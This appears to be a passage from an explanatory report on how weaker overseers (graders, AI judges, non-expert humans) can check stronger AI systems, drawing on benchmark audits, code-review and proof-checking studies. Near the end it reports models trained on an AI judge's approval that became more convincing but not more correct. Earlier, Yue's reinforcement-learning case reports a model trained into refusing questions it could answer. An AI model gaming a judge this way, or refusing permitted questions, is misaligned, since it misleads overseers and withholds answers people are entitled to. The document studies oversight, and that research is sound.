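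Their judges only compared answers. A judge that also reads the system's reasoning might recognise a right answer it could not have found itself, or be persuaded to accept a wrong one. Either way, a judge that sees only disputes will miss any error the overseer and system share, because they won't disagree about it.

### Physicists re-mark six tests

Ansari and colleagues carried out much of this procedure on six physics benchmarks, standard sets of questions with answer keys. The overseer was the grader, a program or AI model that compares a system's final answer with the key.

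The grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol on 250 questions from four of the benchmarks. The model had up to five attempts on two of these benchmarks and a single attempt on the other two. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists reviewed every question in their sample, whatever the model had answered.

Three of the benchmarks take their questions from existing exercises and exams. The physicists traced 91 of the 152 rejections on these benchmarks to the grader, 57 to a faulty question or answer key, and only 4 to the model.

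Graders misjudged 88 of 130 rejected answers on the two benchmarks that compare formulas by fixed rules, but only 7 of 120 on the two where an AI model helped with the marking. On the latter two, nearly all the other faults were in the questions and answer keys. One question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or timing. The model being tested replied that the question couldn't be answered from the information given, and the grader marked this wrong because the answer key gave 33 nanoseconds.

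The physicists then corrected or removed the faulty questions and marked new answers with a better grader. These are GPT-5.6-Sol's average scores over repeated attempts:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
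| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These rises have different causes. On HLE-Physics, the physicists removed 86 questions that the model had failed in the audit run. That alone could lift a score of 47% to as much as 82%, so it may account for the whole rise. On PHYBench, removing questions could lift the score to only about 30%, so most of the rise must come from better marking. On CritPt, the model scored 83% on the physicists' sample of 56 questions before they repaired any, so the official score was low mainly because of how the answers were marked.

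The audit is good evidence about correct answers that were rejected, but it provides little evidence about wrong answers that were accepted. On the four benchmarks where the physicists saw only rejected answers, nobody reviewed the 252 questions that had passed. If the model had matched a wrong key, or the grader had accepted a wrong answer, the question stayed in the set and counted as correct.

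The reviewers also knew they were looking at a model's answer and saw a preliminary review by an AI, which may have pulled them towards its view. Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected cases and disagreed on 56, which a third review then settled. In 34 of these, they disagreed only over whether the grader or the question was at fault. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. The final count was 12 errors by the model. Even if the model had been at fault in all 22 disputed cases, the count could not have risen above 34, so at least 216 of the 250 rejections would still have been unsound.

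The specialists in Chandra and colleagues' study took more care over marking. They asked for numbers instead of formulas so that no grader would have to decide whether two expressions were equal. Even so, they corrected their own solutions after GPT-6 Astra disagreed. These corrections are credible because the specialists had good reason to defend their original work.

But a mistake shared by Astra and a specialist would have stayed hidden, because nothing would have prompted a recheck. Shared mistakes are possible because some specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

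The base-rate effect appears here too. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved only 21 of the 50 problems when it had web access, so most of its disagreements with the same specialists were its own mistakes.

### How well AI judges match specialists

Physics problems have definite answers. For medical notes or literature reviews, researchers usually take specialists' judgment as the standard and measure how often an AI judge agrees with it.

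*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose plain agreement rates it compared, LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was 89% for checking individual facts in hospital summaries and 73% for rating mental-health counselling.

Such figures can flatter a judge. If most outputs are fine, a judge that approves everything will agree with the experts most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

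> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, the judge agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.59, because they would have agreed about half the time by chance.

A judge's agreement rate also depends on whether it is measured against any one expert or the majority. Another judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

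Testing a checker on deliberately altered material can reveal weaknesses that don't show up on the original material. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 on versions that the researchers had altered.

Dietetics has been harder for AI judges. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2024) compared them with dietitians and mental-health specialists. Agreement was often around 65%, according to a summary by Hossain and colleagues. On specific aspects such as accuracy, the judge agreed less with the dietitians than with the mental-health specialists, and telling it to act as an expert helped only sometimes. The study's judges are now old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

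Literature reviews give a newer and more worrying example. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared pairs of reviews on topics they knew, without being told who or what had written each one. They agreed with each other on which review was more useful 86% of the time, while an AI judge, Qwen3-235B, agreed with them 61% of the time. The researchers ranked human-written drafts first among ten sources, and the judge ranked them eighth. As in the multiple-choice data, a weak overseer marked down better work.

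A second AI judge agreed with Qwen3-235B 75% of the time, more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts. Two judges may agree only because they have the same preferences. A judge that gives the same verdict repeatedly isn't necessarily right either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

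Low agreement between the judge and the experts can reflect disagreement among the experts themselves. On whether the citations supported a review's claims, the experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time, and the judge matched them 55% of the time. When experts disagree that often, their verdicts can't be used to tell a good judge from a poor one. Where the experts did agree, they could also teach the judge. When Zhao and colleagues showed the judge earlier expert verdicts on similar reviews, the correlation between its overall ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

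### What to write in the log

A log of overrides is useful only if somebody can later work out what would have happened without them. Each entry needs the system's original output, the overseer's verdict and reason, the output that was released, and the versions of the system and overseer. The overseer should record its reason before anyone knows how the case turned out. If it chooses from a short list, such as factual error, private information or style, somebody can count which reasons tend to prove correct. The log should also include cases where the overseer had doubts but deferred, because they show which errors it might have caught.

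The log should also record the type of case, since an average can hide a serious fault in one small category. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. AI judges gave the rewards, and the model could either answer a factual question or say it didn't know.

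One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, although its overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal. When Yue blocked the reply "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

To confirm that the twelve false alarms were the cause, Yue changed only those verdicts by hand, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. The judge wasn't needed, because rewarding the model for the answer that most of its earlier attempts agreed on worked as well as using the answer key, and the model kept naming the capitals.

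### When the experts are weaker than the system

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether the overseer or the system is right. For the strongest systems, the available experts may be less accurate than the system they are judging.

Huang and colleagues tested how reliably experts check AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists and had AI tools write reports on questions the specialists had posed in their own fields. Among the claims to be checked, they hid 143 that they already knew to be right or wrong, 120 with errors they had planted and 23 that were sound.

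The specialists judged 61% of the 143 claims correctly, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim. They must have caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many sound claims they wrongly rejected.

The specialists did much better when they judged between their own verdicts and an AI agent's. The agent checked the same claims and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed with a specialist. The specialist then weighed both cases and decided again. In the first round, specialist and agent disagreed on 63 of the 143 claims, and the agent was right on 40 of them. The specialists switched to the agent's view on 32 of those 40, and kept their own verdict on 19 of the 23 where they had been right.

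They therefore settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly (81%). Always deferring to the agent would have settled 40 correctly, and always keeping their own first verdict would have settled 23. People who were weaker than the agent at checking claims unaided could still judge well between two arguments when they could see the evidence.

After two more rounds with stronger agents, the specialists' accuracy reached 91%. Part of this gain may come from taking a second look. A person can also confirm errors like these once somebody points to the right source, but few of the hardest questions can be settled that way. In the first round, specialist and agent were both wrong on another 16 claims, and the specialists corrected none of them.

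Refereeing also took less time than the original checking. The three rounds together took about a third of the experts' total time, since fewer claims were in dispute each time. Settling a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round would have given almost the same final accuracy (89.5%), but settling only a quarter would have given 76%.

This suggests that overseers with no stronger authority to appeal to should use a standard that stays open to correction. Huang and colleagues record a reason for every verdict, let any new checker challenge the verdict with evidence, and number each version of the answer key. A key revised this way could drift towards the habits of the agents that challenge it, so the researchers plan a new expert review once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

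Planted errors remain useful here because they are known to be errors regardless of anyone's expertise. Waiting also remains useful in fields where events eventually show who was right.

The referee won't be able to settle every dispute, and should record those cases as unsettled instead of awarding them to the more impressive party. Suppose the referee sides with the overseer in 8 of 50 disputes and with the system in 32, and can't settle the other 10. The overseer was then right in between 16% and 36% of the disputes, before allowing for sampling error. If the stakes put the threshold for intervening at 50%, the ten unsettled cases don't affect the decision. If the threshold is 25%, the trial results don't yet settle whether the overseer should intervene.

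## Separating what the overseer can check from what it cannot

An overseer that couldn't have written a technical report can still add up its columns and open its sources, and may do this as reliably as an expert. So it can sort the output into parts and correct only those where its lack of expertise makes no difference, rather than accept or reject the whole.

### Why checking is sometimes easier than producing

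Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, because the checker doesn't have to repeat the search. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 work. Solving a Sudoku also takes searching, but checking a completed one only requires looking at each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged.

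Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the difficulty is knowing a fact that the overseer doesn't know. An overseer that doesn't know which enzyme a drug blocks can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right. Claims that nothing better exists are also hard to check. It is easy to confirm that a delivery route is 300 kilometres long, but hard to confirm that no other route is shorter.

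Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the difference across 37 language models and nine sets of tasks. One model answered each question, and another marked the answer right or wrong without seeing the key. They measured the benefit like this:

> verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − system's accuracy

The gain was larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for general knowledge or specialist science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. It was also larger when the checker and the system came from different model families. The checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the system's.

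Lu and colleagues attributed matrix multiplication's place in the group with smaller gains to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product, but the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one in the 1970s. You multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes each trial at most half the time, so it passes all twenty of twenty trials less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, a trial takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. Whether a task is easy to check can therefore depend on which methods and tools the overseer has.

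A gentler policy than rewriting is to have the system make a fresh attempt after each rejection until the overseer accepts one. Verifier gain measures how much this improves accuracy. In the earlier example of a system that is right 95% of the time, 760 of the 770 outputs the overseer accepted were right (98.7%), so the gain could be as high as 3.7 points. Most of that overseer's flags were false alarms, but these do little harm because the next attempt is usually right too. If the system repeats the same mistake every time, the gain is zero and the retries only add cost.

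### Six kinds of check

The parts of an output differ in what the overseer needs in order to check them.

1. Running a test takes no understanding of how the program works. A failure shows that something is wrong, though the fault may lie in the test or in the overseer's own computer.
2. Recomputing a figure takes a calculator, provided that the output states both the inputs and the operation.
3. Opening a cited source takes access and careful reading. It shows whether the source supports the claim, but not whether the source is right.
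4. Checking consistency takes patience. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.
5. Confirming that the task was the one asked for takes knowledge of the request. The overseer may know this better than the system does. *Specifications* (2024), a paper on making work with language models more like engineering, warns that checking may fail if the request was ambiguous.
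6. Judging expert content takes the expertise that a weak overseer lacks.

### A technical report with ten claims

Suppose a water company asks an AI system whether replacing the pumps at one station would save money over the next ten years. The overseer is an office manager with no engineering training. She has the request, the meter readings, the cited sources and a calculator.

| Claim in the report | What the overseer does and finds | Decision |
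|---|---|---|
| 1. The station used 2.4 million kWh last year. | Adds up the twelve meter readings and gets 2.4 million. | Leave alone |
| 2. New pumps would use 18% less, saving 432,000 kWh a year. | Confirms that 18% of 2.4 million is 432,000, but can't judge the 18%. | Leave alone |
| 3. At 25p per kWh, this saves £180,000 a year. | Multiplies and gets £108,000. | Correct |
| 4. The pumps cost £540,000, so they pay for themselves in three years. | Divides by £108,000 and gets five years. | Correct |
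| 5. The manufacturer's data sheet gives an efficiency of 84%. | Opens the data sheet and finds "84% at full flow". | Correct, by adding "at full flow" |
| 6. The attached program reproduces the 18% figure. | Runs it, and it stops because a file is missing. | Query |
| 7. The pumps run at full flow on most days. | Finds "usually at part flow" in another section. | Query |
| 8. Replacing the pumps is cheaper over twenty years. | Rereads the request, which says ten years. | Query, and ask for the ten-year comparison |
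| 9. The inlet pressure is high enough to prevent vapour bubbles from damaging the pumps. | Has no way to check this. | Leave alone |
| 10. The existing valves can withstand the faster shutdown. | Has no way to check this, and a burst main would be serious. | Leave alone, and escalate |

She can correct claims 3 and 4 because the inputs are on the page and anyone who repeats the sum will get the same result. She may also notice that ten years of savings at the corrected rate come to £1.08 million, twice the price of the pumps. A full answer to the ten-year question also needs maintenance and borrowing costs, so she should ask the system for that comparison rather than write her own figure into the report as the answer.

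The best question she can draw from the table comes from reading claims 5 and 7 together. If the pumps usually run at part flow, an efficiency measured at full flow may not apply, and the 18% saving may depend on that efficiency. She can't answer the question, but she found it by opening one document and comparing two sentences.

She learns little about claims 9 and 10 from checking claims 1 to 8, because a system can be reliable with sums and still misjudge a valve, or the other way round.

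An overseer can also misjudge whether it can check a claim. The editor who changed "not significantly different" to "the same" treated a statistical claim as a matter of wording. Before correcting anything, it helps to ask whether a stranger could repeat the check from written instructions and get the same result. Strangers told to multiply 432,000 by 0.25 should get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a sentence reads better.

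### Strong systems make errors that are harder to find

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models mark one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the errors made by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The weaker models often contradicted themselves, while the stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looked sound.

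If a system is right 95% of the time and a checker catches 17% of its errors, the checker would have to flag fewer than 1% of the right outputs for even half of its flags to be correct.

The checkers wrongly rejected correct answers more often on harder problems. They tended to work out their own answer and compare, and in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, that answer contained a mistake. When the system was strong, using GPT-4o as the checker improved the results little more than using a much smaller model did.

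Those models are now old, but current ones have much the same trouble with code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) took requests from 140 open-source Python projects and graded AI agents' work with hidden tests from the projects' developers. For each of ten models, they collected 109 wrong implementations that the model had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 pieces of code without being told which model had written each one. They could write and run their own tests.

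Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the right code. The table shows two of each kind. The last column is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that guesses at random.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected | Detection minus false alarms |
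|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Opus 5.5 had the best score of the ten. According to Cuadron and Gupta, the agents complete about 95% of requests when given one at a time. At that accuracy, about 13% of Opus 5.5's rejections would be correct. For GPT-6 Astra the figure would be 5%, the same as rejecting code at random. Astra solved 49 of 50 research problems in physics, so a model can be very good at producing answers without being good at checking them.

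The test was deliberately hard. The models that wrote the wrong code had already judged it finished, so the most obvious failures were probably gone. Overseers do face this kind of error, since agents hand over work they judge to be done. The three strict reviewers each accepted more of their own wrong code (68% to 82%) than of the other models' (37% to 52%).

The reviewers who could run tests did so badly because they had to decide what to test. Running a test is an easy check only if whoever wrote the test knows what the program should do. In a related trial, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed the full set in only 30% to 56% of cases.

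A reliable outside check helped agents even when it gave them very little information. In the main experiment, agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, and completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when they learned from outside only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. In trials with two of the models, one round of feedback naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds reporting only that verification had failed.

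False rejections did surprisingly little harm in this arrangement. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, they told the agents to look again but didn't impose a change, and the agents left the work in working order about 98% of the time. So an overseer who can't read code may do more good by trying the finished program and reporting what happened than by asking a second model for an opinion on the code. However, the repair rounds also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked.

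### Judging a research design with one planted flaw

The sixth kind of check, judging expert content, has no test to run. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do it. Each of its 1,858 pairs contains a description of an experiment from a well-regarded machine-learning paper and a second version with one planted flaw, such as tuning one method more carefully than its rival or letting test data leak into training. The typical edit changed 2% of a description of about 1,050 words.

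A model saw both versions of a design, in each order, and had to pick the sounder one. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it scored each design separately, it gave the original a higher score in 68.8% of a sample of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The second test is closer to an overseer's real job, because an overseer seldom has a sound version of the same design for comparison.

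These scores are hard to translate into an error rate for everyday work. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy, which lowers the scores. They also estimated, from a review by people with graduate training, that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, so even a perfect judge might score below 100%. But real proposals can have several interacting flaws that no one has made easy to spot.

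The models often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. One chose a design that leaked information into training because the description disclosed the leak. Another criticised leaving failed runs out of a comparison when the original design was shown first, but praised the same choice when the original was shown second. The models also tended to favour designs that followed common practice or gave more detail. Non-experts also rely on these signs, which were misleading here.

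On 896 harder pairs of designs, Ebadian and colleagues found that two models did much better when told that one design had a flaw and what type it was than when asked only which design was sounder. A real overseer doesn't know the type in advance, but it can work through a list of questions, such as whether test data could have reached the training, whether both methods got the same tuning, and whether the measure matches the claim. Since every pair in the experiment was supposed to contain a flaw, the results don't show how many false alarms such a list would cause on sound designs. It is therefore better for the overseer to ask the system about a suspected flaw than to correct the design itself.

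### Accepting a proof that the overseer could not have written

In mathematics, a machine can check part of the expert content. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write definitions, statements and proofs. A core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the ones before it. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, and nobody has to read the proof. The capability gap doesn't matter for this part of the work, because the kernel can check a proof without any mathematical insight.

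Some further checks are almost as mechanical. A proof can cheat by adding an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, so the overseer should have Lean list every axiom the theorem relies on. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper whose Lean code Claude helped to write, reports only Lean's three standard axioms. The overseer also has to run the code, which can take a powerful computer. The mathematician Anthropic asked to look at the code for its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and had to borrow a 96-core machine.

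That mathematician describes the episode in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about what such claims mean. The post also discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches.

### Whether the theorem is the one that was meant

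The proof assistant's kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but somebody still has to check the formal statement against what people meant. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false but looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

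That mistake would come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. For example, "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because no such primes exist. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that a formal theorem may rest on a condition that nothing satisfies, or may be weaker than intended. For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

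Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Reading them at one line a second without a break would take more than five years, so the only practical way to check them is by machine.

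An overseer can still read a summary of what the proofs cover, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs guarantee that programs built around 239 existing tests finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. This rules out a large class of security holes, but it doesn't show that the libraries give the right results, since a library that opened every photograph as a blank image could meet the same guarantee.

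Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and OpenAI had proved that its quantum version exists. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof, including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the Millennium Prize problem on the subject. In early November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

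Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They needed to know what a proof of the right theorem would show, but they did not need to find the proof themselves. A less expert overseer would have had no reason to suspect that the first test was too weak, and should have asked people like them whether it was strong enough.

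The committee also reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. The kernel can't detect this, because missing credit doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. A weak overseer can ask the system which earlier results it used and check that the paper cites them. Deciding whether the credit is fair takes someone who knows the field and its history.

On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material before reviewing it. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about. Any overseer can do the same with the parts of an output it leaves alone because it can't check them. In the pump report, marking claims 9 and 10 as unreviewed would stop a later reader from mistaking the office manager's silence for approval.

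## Answering independently before reading the system's answer

The office manager read each figure in the pump report before she checked it. This didn't affect her sums, because twelve meter readings have the same total whatever she has just read. On a harder question, an overseer who reads the system's answer first may be drawn to it and give up a better answer of its own, an effect called anchoring.

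Comparing two ways of combining two AI models shows how much anchoring matters. In review, the system answers, and the overseer reads that answer and returns the final version. In selection, both models answer alone and a fixed rule picks one of the two answers. Each arrangement takes two model calls. Selection can't improve on the better of the two answers, but when both models are right, the final answer is always right.

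### Ninety-six reviews against the stronger model alone

Zhang and Shrestha compared the two arrangements using 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They formed 48 pairs and had each model in a pair review the other's answers, which gave 96 review directions. The tasks were 2,500 questions in mathematics, 2,500 in general and specialist knowledge, 832 in programming and 901 in reasoning. A program marked every answer. The capability gap within a pair ranged from 0.5 to 39.6 points.

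The usual way to judge a review is to compare the result with the first model's draft, which overstates the benefit of the review when the reviewer is the stronger model. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's math answers, accuracy rose by 33.2 points over Llama alone. But Qwen3-8B working alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the reviewed answers, so reading Llama's drafts had lowered its accuracy. Zhang and Shrestha therefore compared every result with the stronger model working alone.

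When the weaker model reviewed, significant losses outnumbered gains 22 to 8, and the average change across all 48 directions was −1.6 points. When the stronger model reviewed, it scored an average of 3.1 points below its solo accuracy and exceeded that accuracy in only one direction.

Weak reviewers did more harm when the gap was larger. They significantly lowered accuracy in 10 of the 13 directions with a gap of at least 14 points, and in 12 of the other 35. Across the pairs, the result was about 1.5 points lower for each extra 10 points of gap. In one of the wider pairs, Qwen3-8B lost 12 points when Llama-3.2-3B reviewed its code. Weak reviewers could succeed when the gap was small, but most didn't. Of the 26 that were less than 8 points behind, 7 beat the stronger model and 7 did significant harm.

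On an average of 7.5% of all questions, the weaker model alone was right where the stronger one was wrong or left the question unsolved. Most of that potential gain was lost in review.

### How a reviewer loses an answer it already had

The table follows an average 1,000 questions through review by the weaker model, sorted by which model was right when working alone.

| Right when working alone | Questions | Right after review | Change from the stronger model alone |
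|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 423 | 404 | −19 |
| Only the stronger model | 182 | 157 | −25 |
| Only the weaker model | 75 | 14 | +14 |
| Neither model | 320 | 14 | +14 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 589 | −16 |

The reviewers made 28 fixes and 44 breaks. At the corresponding rates, the break-even accuracy is about 49%, which is below the stronger models' actual accuracy of about 60%.

On 75 questions, the reviewer had the right answer and the stronger model didn't, but the reviewer kept its answer on only 14 of them. Averaged over the individual directions, it kept the right answer 17% of the time. In about two-thirds of the cases where it didn't keep the right answer, it ended up with the stronger model's wrong answer.

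Stronger reviewers also lose correct answers this way, though less often. One question asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31, and there are 11 of them. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when working alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it worked out the correct limit of 31 but then copied Llama's list and answered 10.

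Zhang and Shrestha ran a control in which reviewers read their own earlier answers, to check whether a second look alone made them change their answers. When a reviewer had first answered correctly and the other model had not, the reviewer kept its answer in 467 of 468 cases in mathematics and 449 of 493 in knowledge. When reviewers read the other model's answers instead, they kept only 306 and 218. Most of the losses therefore came from reading the other model's answers.

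Longer reasoning helped only in part. With its extended thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B solved 482 of 500 mathematics questions alone, up from 414 with the mode off. It then reviewed answers that the larger Qwen3-32B had written without thinking. On 64 questions, Qwen3-8B had been right and Qwen3-32B wrong. Qwen3-8B dropped its right answer on 21 of these after the review, and on 14 of those 21 it switched to Qwen3-32B's answer.

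Anchoring explains why weak reviewers fix so little, but not which of them do harm. Among the close pairs, the reviewers that beat the stronger model carried 23% of the right answers that only they had into their final answers, and the harmful ones carried 25%. But where only the stronger model had been right, the successful reviewers left the answer right 92% of the time, and the harmful ones 72%. A weak overseer that has to review should therefore put avoiding damage to good answers ahead of contributing its own.

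### The same test on stronger coding models

Xiang and colleagues used far more capable models in their code-review experiment. Besides having Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs, they had each model review its own. No arrangement beat Claude working alone:

| Writer | Reviewer | Fixes | Breaks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
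| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |

As with the smaller models, the stronger reviewer improved the weaker model's drafts almost to its own level. GPT-5.5 gained a good deal from reviewing itself, perhaps because it had checked less the first time. It took 39 seconds per task, compared with 86 for Claude.

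Xiang and colleagues read some cases by hand and noticed that helpful reviewers usually repaired one part of a draft and kept the rest, while harmful ones threw out a working method and started again. They didn't count how often each happened. They suggest telling the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene, and to keep the writer's structure when in doubt, but they haven't tested this.

These reviewers couldn't run code, which probably made them look worse than reviewers with tools would. An overseer that can run code can also feed the same random inputs to its own program and the system's, and see where the outputs differ. A difference gives someone a small case to work out by hand, though it doesn't by itself show which program is wrong.

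### Letting a rule choose between two answers

Zhang and Shrestha's selector is a small statistical model that estimates the chance that each of the two answers is right. It uses numerical features of the answers, such as their length, whether they agree, and the probability each model assigned to its own words (a kind of confidence score). It returns the weaker model's answer only if that answer has the higher estimated chance of being right.

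The selector was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, significantly better in 19 of the 48 pairs and significantly worse in none. It also beat review by the weaker model by 2.7 points on average. Selection used 1.9 times as much compute as the stronger model alone, estimated from model size and amount of text. Review by the weaker model used 2.6 times as much, mainly because the reviewer has to read the whole draft.

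That is a modest return for nearly doubling the cost. The selector captured only about 15% of what a perfect chooser would have gained, and in programming its gain was too small to distinguish from chance. It also has to learn from questions with known answers. In mathematics and knowledge, Zhang and Shrestha trained a separate selector for each pair on 1,000 such questions. An organisation needs some of these questions anyway to find out which of its models is stronger, but many organisations won't have 1,000.

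One rule that needed no marked examples returned whichever answer had the higher word-by-word probability under the model that wrote it. It scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone, and was significantly worse in 24 pairs and significantly better in none. Without marked examples, it is safer to always take the stronger model's answer.

It might seem simpler to show the overseer both answers and let it decide. Zhang and Shrestha tried this with a third call, on mathematics and knowledge questions where exactly one of the two models had been right:

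| How the final answer was chosen | Right on these questions |
|---|---|
| The selector | 79.4% |
| Always the stronger model's answer | 73.2% |
| Review by the weaker model | 70.8% |
| The weaker model reads both answers and decides | 57.7% to 62.0%, depending on their order |

The weaker model recovered many of its right answers this way, but it also went back to many of its wrong ones. JEV, a specialised judge that had written neither answer, chose between them much better and brought accuracy to 4.1 points above the stronger model alone. So a model that wrote one of the answers is a poor choice to judge between them, at least when it is the weaker model.

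Another rule gives the overseer one vote among several. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) took seven answers from one model as votes and replaced one with a second model's. Replacing one vote can change the majority only when the seven split four to three, so the second model had no effect on any other question.

When the second model was the weaker one, its vote lowered accuracy by 11.2 points on the 51 evenly split cases out of 380, or about 1.5 points overall. Each vote in that test recorded only whether an answer was right, which requires an answer key. When Shu let the models vote for actual answers, as a real system would, the loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. Giving a weak overseer only a single vote limits the damage it can do, but nothing in this result suggests that the vote is worth adding.

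### Committing to an answer first

One remedy for anchoring is to make the overseer write down its own answer before it considers the system's. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using models trained on school mathematics problems with an AI judge's approval as the reward. The judge came to approve 94% of the answers, though only 20% were right. When the judge was told to recompute the problem with the proposed answer in front of it, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first and accept only a match, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers.

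The improvement has a simple explanation. If the judge's answer really is independent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Hence

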